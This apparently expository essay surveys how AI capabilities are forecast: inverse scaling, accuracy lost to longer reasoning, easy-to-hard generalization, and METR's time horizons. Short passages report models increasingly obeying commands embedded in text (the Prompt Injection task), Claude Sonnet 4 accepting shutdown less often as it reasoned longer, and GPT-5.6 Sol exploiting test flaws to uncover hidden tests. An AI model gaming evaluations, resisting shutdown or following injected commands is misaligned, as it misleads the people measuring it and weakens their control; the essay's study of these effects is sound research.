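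The account has a serious weakness as a forecasting tool because it fits either result. If a score recovers, the model has learned the real task, and if it doesn't, the model is not yet large enough. Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative and did not test it, and McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody knows how to predict the scale at which performance on a given task will recover.

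McKenzie and colleagues make one distinction that resembles a prediction. They consider recovery plausible for tasks with a distractor or misleading examples, and harder to predict for tasks where models rely on memorized text or imitate flaws in their training data. By their count, PaLM improved on seven of the eleven tasks. These were four of the six in the first group and three of the five in the second, which are similar rates. But all three tasks on which the largest model beat the smallest are in the first group. This is weak evidence for the account, because there were only eleven tasks and McKenzie and colleagues already knew PaLM's results when they wrote.

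The account could be more useful if forecasters measured the two tasks separately. A model that scores well below chance can't just be guessing, so it must have picked up something that bears on the answer. A forecaster could then see whether the hidden ability was growing by asking the model to calculate the expected value of a bet directly, or by removing the misleading examples. Wei and colleagues caution that such a test would be imperfect, because the two tasks may affect each other when they appear together.

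Their own data allow a rough check. On Hindsight Neglect, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 90.8% with step-by-step reasoning and 44.8% without it. The largest model scored 88.3% without reasoning, so the smaller model's result with reasoning would have been a good early sign. But on Memo Trap, reasoning raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score to 90.4%, while the largest model scored only 40.2% without it. Drawing out an ability in a small model therefore shows that the ability exists, but not that a larger model will use it without being prompted to reason.

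Trends can also reverse for the worse. In the Prompt Injection task, the model must repeat or capitalize a sentence that contains a command, such as to list the seven dwarfs, without obeying the command. The smallest models could not copy the sentence. Performance improved up to about 10^21 operations of training compute, as models learned to follow the examples, and then declined as they became able to follow the command. A safety team that tested only models below that level would have seen steady progress against an attack that larger models were more likely to fall for.

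### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Performance can also decline when a model reasons for longer before it answers, as Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) showed with tasks they designed for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

The simplest is a counting question with irrelevant numbers added. In one example, someone has a board game and a video game, there is a 13% chance that they are imported, and the model must count the games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2 without extended reasoning. With a large reasoning budget, it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. Over many such questions, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

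In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Including a few examples of students with their grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

To measure the effect of reasoning length, Gema and colleagues told the model how much to reason in some experiments. In others, they collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method often showed larger drops in accuracy. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 on the counting questions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. But a model may write more because it is confused, so this comparison can't show that length caused the errors. On logic puzzles, longer answers were usually less accurate, while setting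 a larger reasoning budget had mixed effects. The drop in Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because it appeared with both methods.

These tasks are artificial, and the same researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) suggests that the problem extends to questions that mainly require factual knowledge.

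Safety tests could miss problems because developers may test a model with little reasoning and then let users run it with much more. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being shut down. As reasoning increased, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of their 15 tests of this kind showed flat or noisy trends, so longer reasoning is unlikely to make models less safe in general. But a test with short reasoning would have missed the change in Claude Sonnet 4.

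### Which declines persist

Gema and colleagues also gave nine of the original prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens however long they reasoned, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The experiment varied reasoning length, not model size, but scores this high leave little room for a decline of any kind.

Progress on Memo Trap has been less consistent. The two OpenAI models improved on it with longer reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without. The retest left out Sig Figs and Prompt Injection. McKenzie and colleagues had singled out prompt injection as likely to keep getting worse with scale, because the usual training does not teach a model to separate trusted instructions from other text. They said developers could reduce the problem by marking the different parts of the input.

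Performance also still declines with size on some questions in ordinary benchmarks. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 standard questions, and that asking for short answers cut the gap on these from 44 to 15 percentage points. This evidence deserves little weight because Hakim picked the 115 questions for small models' better results on them. The gap was therefore bound to be large, and some of it would probably have disappeared under any new prompt.

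*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 19 openly available models that process both images and text. It compares smaller and larger models from the same family on individual categories of question, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, the smaller model got at least five more questions right. In one such category, which asks models to solve a visual jigsaw, the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 84% and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62%.

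Some of the 375 cases are probably due to chance. Only about a third would pass the usual test of statistical significance, even before correction for the thousands of comparisons. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data or how they process images. But 13 categories showed a decline in at least three of the four families, which is harder to attribute to chance or one developer's choices.

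In 87% of the declines Saxena and colleagues found, accuracy both rose and fell as model size increased within a family, so a lower score from one larger model is weak evidence that the next larger one will score lower still.

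## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers tested models without training them further. In studies of easy-to-hard generalization, researchers instead train a model on easy problems and test whether it gets better at hard ones. Much of the interest comes from safety research. People can reliably write correct answers to easy problems, but on some physics questions even people who have PhDs or are studying for them are wrong up to 40% of the time. If training on easy problems is enough, nobody has to supply answers to the hard ones.

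In the usual experiment, researchers train one copy of a model on easy problems and another on the same number of hard problems, and leave a third untrained. Then they test all three on new hard problems.

### The recovery ratio

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, summarize the result as a ratio:

recovery = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

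All three terms are scores on the hard test. "Easy" is the score of the copy trained on easy problems, and "hard" that of the copy trained on hard ones. Some invented scores show how the ratio behaves:

| Untrained | Trained on easy problems | Trained on hard problems | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 48% | 60% | −20% |

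In the third row, recovery is perfect, but the model still fails 96% of the time. The ratio compares two kinds of training and does not measure how good the model is. It is also unstable when training on hard problems barely improves the score. If the untrained copy scores 50% and the hard-trained copy 52%, a change of one percentage point in the easy-trained copy's score changes recovery by 50 percentage points.

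### High recovery from a few easy examples

Hase and colleagues mainly tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In their main experiments, they "trained" the model by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In others, they used 160 examples to finetune the model or to train a simple classifier on its internal activations.

They defined difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and how badly a group of smaller models predicted the answer. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

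| Questions | Easy | Hard | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science, mathematics and computing) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia) | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |

Recovery was between 70% and 100% on all four, but only the ARC figure is precise. The interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well above 100%. The estimates are imprecise partly because there was often little improvement to recover. Ten examples drawn from all difficulty levels raised the score on the whole ARC test from 86% to 92%, and on the MMLU questions from 48% to 57%. Recovery is a ratio of such small differences, so an error of two or three points in any of the scores can change it greatly.

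Hase and colleagues suggest that the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it anything new. This is plausible, since ten school questions can hardly teach college physics. The examples might only have shown the model how to format its answers, so they also tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Scores on the hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the examples, which suggests that format was not the whole explanation. They could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions before.

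Training on easy problems can even work better than training on hard ones if people make more mistakes in answering the hard ones. Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some of the MMLU training questions, with an error rate twice as high for hard questions as for easy ones. Once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard answers were wrong, the model trained on easy questions did better on the hard test than the model trained on hard questions.

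Recovery fell as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, high-school examples recovered 97%, eighth-grade science examples 74%, and third-grade science examples 57%. The high-school examples came from the same benchmark as the test, so part of the drop from 97% to 74% may be due to the change of source. The eighth-grade and third-grade examples both came from ARC, so the drop from 74% to 57% is better evidence of an effect of difficulty.

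### A grader trained on easier mathematics

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that grades solutions might generalize better than a model that writes them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. Using only answers to easy problems, they trained one model to write solutions and another to grade them step by step.

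One use of the grader is to choose between solutions. The solver writes many solutions to a problem, and each counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by its grade. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver got 52.5% of 500 test problems right. A simple majority vote over 256 solutions, without the grader, reached at most 46.0%. The grader's advantage was larger on the hard problems, as expected if training on easy problems generalizes to hard ones. The results were similar in programming, where the models trained only on introductory problems. Using a grader to pick the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%, and of competition problems from 1% to 3%.

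Sun and colleagues also used the grader for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Because the grader supplied the reward, the model could practise on hard problems without anyone knowing the answers. The table shows how two 7-billion-parameter models scored with one attempt per problem. One had learned from the worked solutions in PRM800K and the other from those in MetaMath.

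| Model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| PRM800K, after | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| MetaMath, before | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| MetaMath, after | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 34.0%, which beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels. But nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. The scores imply that 262 of the 500 problems were hard, so after reinforcement learning the PRM800K model solved seven more hard problems and the MetaMath model solved three more. Gains that small could be due to luck, so the voting results are much better evidence for easy-to-hard generalization than the reinforcement learning results.

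### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues divided each of their six benchmarks into ten equal bins, from the questions that models most often got right to those they most often got wrong. They finetuned seven models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine.

Models improved most on bins close to the one they had trained on. For example, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin of MMLU-Pro did well on neighboring bins, but the benefit faded quickly in the harder half of the scale. In some cases, training on a distant bin made a model perform worse than it had before training. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions to improve on easy ones was no safer than the reverse.

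Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated easy-to-hard generalization because it relied on human ideas of difficulty. Their hardest bin includes a third-grade test question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. A college question about classifying an enzyme is in the easiest bin. If many "hard" questions are easy for models, a model trained on easy questions may do well on a hard test without having learned anything about hard questions.

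This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found high recovery when they defined difficulty using smaller models' predictions. The baseline probably matters too. Kordi and colleagues started with models already trained to follow instructions. If easy examples mainly bring out what a model already knows, that earlier training may have brought out most of it before the experiment began.

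The two groups also report different quantities. Kordi and colleagues report the improvement over the untrained model, which is the numerator of the recovery ratio. On ARC, this improvement was close to zero whichever bin they used for training. Training on easy questions didn't help on hard ones, but neither did training on other questions, so there was almost no gain to recover. This result is compatible with the other group's experiment, where training on easy questions recovered 96% of a small gain.

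Finally, the studies differ in the difficulty gaps they test. Hase and colleagues mostly compared two broad groups of questions, while Kordi and colleagues used ten bins, which let them compare the extremes. For MATH, they used only level 5 problems, so even their easiest bin consists of problems that Sun and colleagues would have called hard. Still, transfer shrank as the gap grew in both the third-grade experiment and the ten-bin comparison.

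### Weak teachers and misleading test sets

Weak-to-strong generalization is a related idea in which the training problems can be hard but the answers are unreliable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, this typically closed about half of the performance gap between the weaker model and a copy of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. When training also rewarded confident predictions, it closed nearly 80% of the gap.

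These percentages are not comparable with the recovery ratio because they are measured from the teacher's score instead of the untrained student's. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the untrained student 75%, the student trained on the teacher's answers 78%, and the student trained on correct answers 80%. The student trained on the teacher's answers recovers 18 of 20 points (90%) when measured from the teacher's score, but 3 of 5 points (60%) when measured from the untrained student's score.

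Recent work has reported higher figures but has not shown that they carry over to other settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning older methods by hand and recovered 23% on a test of chat preferences. A team of AI agents then found a method that recovered 97%. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the score improved by only half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

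Standard test sets may also make such methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting truthful judgments from a model without having correct answers to the hard questions. One was to train a detector of true statements on simple comparisons between numbers, then use it to judge solutions to word problems. The methods became less accurate when the researchers added distracting features, such as a remark that a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions. No method performed reliably under all the complications the researchers tried.

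### Reinforcement learning on problems a model can't solve

Much of the 2026 research on easy and hard training problems concerns reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method developers use to train models to reason. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts at that problem

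Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A forecaster who looks only at pass rates also learns nothing from a problem the model never solves.

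Adding easier problems to training can reduce the number of hard problems a model learns to solve. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 problems that it almost never solved, even in many attempts. When the researchers mixed in 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, it made faster progress on the hard problems at first but ended up solving fewer of them than a model trained on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems that it solved about 60% of the time worked even less well. The researchers attribute this to training concentrating on problems that already earn rewards, at the expense of the rest. Showing the model the beginning of a human solution worked better, and the model could later solve more of the same problems without the hint.

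*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on easy parts of MATH with training it on hard parts. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
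| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |

On all three tests, training on easy problems reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Training on hard ones roughly preserved it, with slight gains on two tests and a slight loss on the third. With longer training on hard problems, the model solved more of the problems it previously couldn't, but it began to forget easy ones. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) similarly found that more attempts at each easy training problem reduced the share of test problems that models solved at least once in 256 tries, while more attempts at each hard training problem increased it.

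MATH-500, the 500-problem set that Sun and colleagues used, is no longer a demanding test. Even a small model can now solve nearly all of the problems if given enough attempts.

Training on hard problems does not always help. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on the hardest group of problems lowered average scores by 1 to 11 points, and problems that models solved some of the time worked best. Different definitions of "hard" probably explain much of why this result differs from Nguyen and colleagues'. Here, the hardest group consisted largely of problems the models never solved, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had removed problems that their model still couldn't solve after training.

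Whether a problem counts as hard can also depend on how long a model's answer can be. When *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) raised the limit on one model's answers from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems counted as hard fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Many had seemed hard only because the model reached the limit before finishing its answer.

Results are more encouraging for tasks in which a harder problem is a larger version of an easier one. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained models could also solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, including some that required combinations with a new structure, though certain structures remained difficult. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found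 that reinforcement learning on small problems also improved performance on larger ones of the same form, but had almost no benefit when the same kind of problem appeared in a different form.

Here too, the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grows. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), training on problems that combine two or four steps raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on six-step problems but by only 7 on eight-step problems. Adding six-step problems to the training set did not further improve accuracy on eight-step problems. Practising the steps separately may help even less. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared models trained on single operations with models trained on tasks that combine them, and concluded that learning the operations in isolation was not enough.

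### What training experiments tell a forecaster

The recovery ratio measures how training affects a model, not whether easy test scores predict hard ones. As with the piano pupils, easy scores may predict hard ones even where easy practice teaches nothing, and easy practice may help even where easy scores predict nothing. Suppose two models both score 95% on an easy test, but one scores 20% on a hard test and the other 60%. Training on easy problems might work as well as training on hard ones for both models, giving each a recovery ratio of 100%, but the easy test still couldn't distinguish them.

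The experiments give forecasters reason to suspect that a model's score on a hard test before finetuning understates its ability, since training on a few easy examples can sometimes reveal an existing ability. Snell and colleagues used finetuning in a similar way to predict when scores would rise above chance. A failure after training on easy problems is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success, because the easy problems may have been too different from the hard ones.

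Training on easy problems can also make easy-test scores a worse predictor of hard-test scores. The results from Sun and colleagues allow a rough check using the logistic curve, on which the log-odds of success on easy and hard items differ by a fixed amount. Before reinforcement learning, the PRM800K model scored 28.2% on easy problems and 12.2% on hard ones, a difference of 1.04 in log-odds. After reinforcement learning, its easy score was 45.4%. If the difference had stayed the same, its hard score would have risen to about 23%, but it was 14.9%. For the MetaMath model, the same calculation predicts a hard score of 21%, but the actual score was 16.0%.

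The calculation is approximate, since each group mixes problems of different difficulty and chance alone typically shifts a score on 262 problems by about 2 percentage points. But both forecasts were too high, as we would expect if training had helped more on the easy problems than on the hard ones. Across the 7-billion-parameter models in that comparison, easy scores ranged from 28% to 54%, while hard scores stayed between 11% and 16%.

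## METR's time horizons, from short software tasks to research work

The difficulty levels of a mathematics benchmark rank problems, but they don't show how much harder level 5 is than level 3. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts two-second questions and a day of programming on one scale, so models from 2019 and 2026 can appear on the same graph. Forecasters have extrapolated from that graph to tasks that take weeks rather than hours, and from self-contained software problems to ordinary research.

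### Timing people and fitting the curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Getting a four-wheeled robot to follow curves quickly despite slipping wheels takes about 30 hours, near the top of the range.

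METR times professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate, usually from an expert.

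An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits this curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

P is the probability of success, and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit estimates two numbers for each model. The 50% horizon h is the task length at which P is 50%, and the slope β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The curve is the logistic curve from educational testing, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

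For example, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With an invented slope of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The horizon at any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The model's horizon is therefore 12 hours at 50% success but only 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 71 minutes, at 80%.

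A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern in METR's results for 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Trying again often doesn't help, so the time a task takes people must leave out much of what makes it hard for a model.

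### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's first graph, from March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5, a factor of 5,400.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The doubling time depended strongly on the starting year:

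| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 5-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

The last two columns extend each trend. All three forecasts use largely the same data and differ only in how many early models the fit includes. The long-run trend's forecast is much too low if progress sped up around 2024, while the short-run trend's is much too high if the recent models did unusually well by chance.

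The new tasks also made the trend steeper, because they lowered the estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

### A forecast that outgrew the test

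Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast on 14 January 2026 the longest horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but recent progress seemed faster, so Cotra chose a median of 24 hours. The 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, this was already more than half of the growth Cotra had expected for the year. On 5 March, Cotra withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

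Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but found the raw results more persuasive. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

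By then the January suite was too easy to check either forecast. Scores on a saturated exam bunch up near 100%, but a time horizon has no maximum, so the same problem appears as a wide confidence interval. A model that passes many of the longest tasks leaves few failures from which to estimate where its ability ends. On 8 May, when METR published its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That limit is well below both of Cotra's central guesses.

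Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find someone to do it. Cotra doubts that very long tasks are the right thing to measure, because people usually divide a project of several months into smaller pieces. METR already avoids counting simple bundles as long tasks, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times.

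On 20 November, METR published results from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, so on this evidence Cotra's January median was too low and the result is near the top of the January range.

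The guess of over 100 hours is harder to judge. A doubling time of 3.6 months would take the horizon from 12 hours in early February to almost exactly 100 hours by the end of December, so the guess agrees with the trend. But the two suites contain different tasks, and most of the human times in the new one are estimates. Either could easily shift a horizon by a factor of two.

### What the estimates are sensitive to

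In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its horizons depend on choices in the analysis. It had just corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by as much as a quarter. Most other reasonable changes to the method would also reduce the recent 50% horizons, but many would raise the 80% horizons.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
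| Shape of the fitted curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps down by 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Little change for most models, down 40% for Opus 4.6 |

The shape of the curve matters because a model's performance on easy tasks affects the estimate of how it does on hard ones. When METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

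The reason is that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon and the slope. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, it predicts that the model will fail a one-minute task about once in 700 attempts. If the model fails more often than that, perhaps through carelessness, the fitted slope has to be shallower. A slope of 0.6 allows about one failure in 50. But a shallower curve also falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so it predicts more success on long tasks than the data support. Without the careless failures, the curve can be steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours. A forecaster who uses only the 50% horizon could mistake an improvement on easy tasks for a decline.

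The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated times are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

So few long tasks remain unsolved that a single one can matter. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20. (The 14.5 hours appears to be the figure from before METR's correction.)

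The scoring rule can change the estimated horizon more than any choice of curve. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, it used early submissions to uncover hidden tests. eWeek reported in July 2026 that counting these attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The scoring rule will affect forecasts more if models become better at finding such flaws.

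The growth rate is less sensitive to how task lengths are estimated than the horizons themselves are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

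This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so their ratios don't change. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, those tasks would look shorter than they should. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

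Uncertainty about horizon levels is therefore a smaller problem than it appears for forecasting when models will reach a given horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by just over four months. The choice of trend matters more. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 160 hours takes 11 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and two years if it doubles every 196 days.

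### Equal ratios that are unequal gains

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, and fitted a curve relating difficulty to human time, requiring only that difficulty never fall as human time increases.

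The relationship between how long tasks take people and how difficult they are for models was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people 25 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 3. An increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects a much smaller gain in ability than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph.

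Suppose, for example, that 3-minute tasks have a difficulty of 0, 30-minute tasks a difficulty of 0.3, and 5-hour tasks a difficulty of 2.3.

| Ability | 50% horizon | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 minutes | 50% | 43% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 30 minutes | 57% | 50% | 12% |
| 2.3 | 5 hours | 91% | 88% | 50% |

The first tenfold increase changes each success rate by at most 7 percentage points. The next one raises the success rate on 5-hour tasks from 12% to 50%. If the horizon went from 3 to 30 minutes in a year and ability kept growing at the same speed, the horizon would take almost seven years to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though a forecaster might expect it to take one.

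Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. On average it did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures, mostly because it made better predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's graph after rescaling. They suggest that METR's method may have tracked ability well while giving somewhat misleading numbers of minutes. If so, the trend can still help a forecaster judge how fast models are improving, even if the horizon at a given date is wrong.

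The same problem could recur with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks of 100 or 1,000 hours, and a standard fit would not reveal a new flat or steep stretch. A small gain in ability could raise the horizon from a week to several months on a flat stretch, while on a steep one the horizon could stall even though models were improving as fast as before.

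Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of AI success, for short and long tasks alike. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time correlated only weakly with success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and others that found a similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks. In other areas that METR examined, horizons also grew exponentially but were at different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

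### Work that needs judgment

A program can check the result of every task in METR's January suite. Much of the work that developers use to train models by reinforcement learning can also be checked this way, which is one reason to doubt that the trend will extend to other work. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If this training caused much of the recent growth, horizons on checkable tasks could outpace ability on other work, as scores on easy mathematics problems did in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

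METR's November update included some tasks that are harder to check. In one, models designed tests of AI ability that METR might use, and METR's staff graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

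Models made some progress on the design task. Faisal reports that a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar", while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". But two grades are too few to show a trend, and METR doesn't have enough such tasks to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks like these are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

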